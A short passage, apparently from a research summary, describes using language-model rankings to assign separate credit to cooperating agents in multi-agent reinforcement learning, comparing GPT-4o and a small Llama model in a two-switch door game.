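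With several agents, the language model ranks each situation from one agent's point of view and assumes that the agent's teammates will act well. In one game, two agents must press two switches to open a door. A shared reward goes to both even if one stands idle, while separate rankings can credit the agent that did the work. With GPT-4o's rankings, the agents reached the best possible result within 250,000 steps, faster than agents trained on shared rewards. Rankings from a small Llama model failed in this game but worked in two others. The agents never spoke to each other and all had the same goal, so these results provide little evidence about negotiators with opposed interests.
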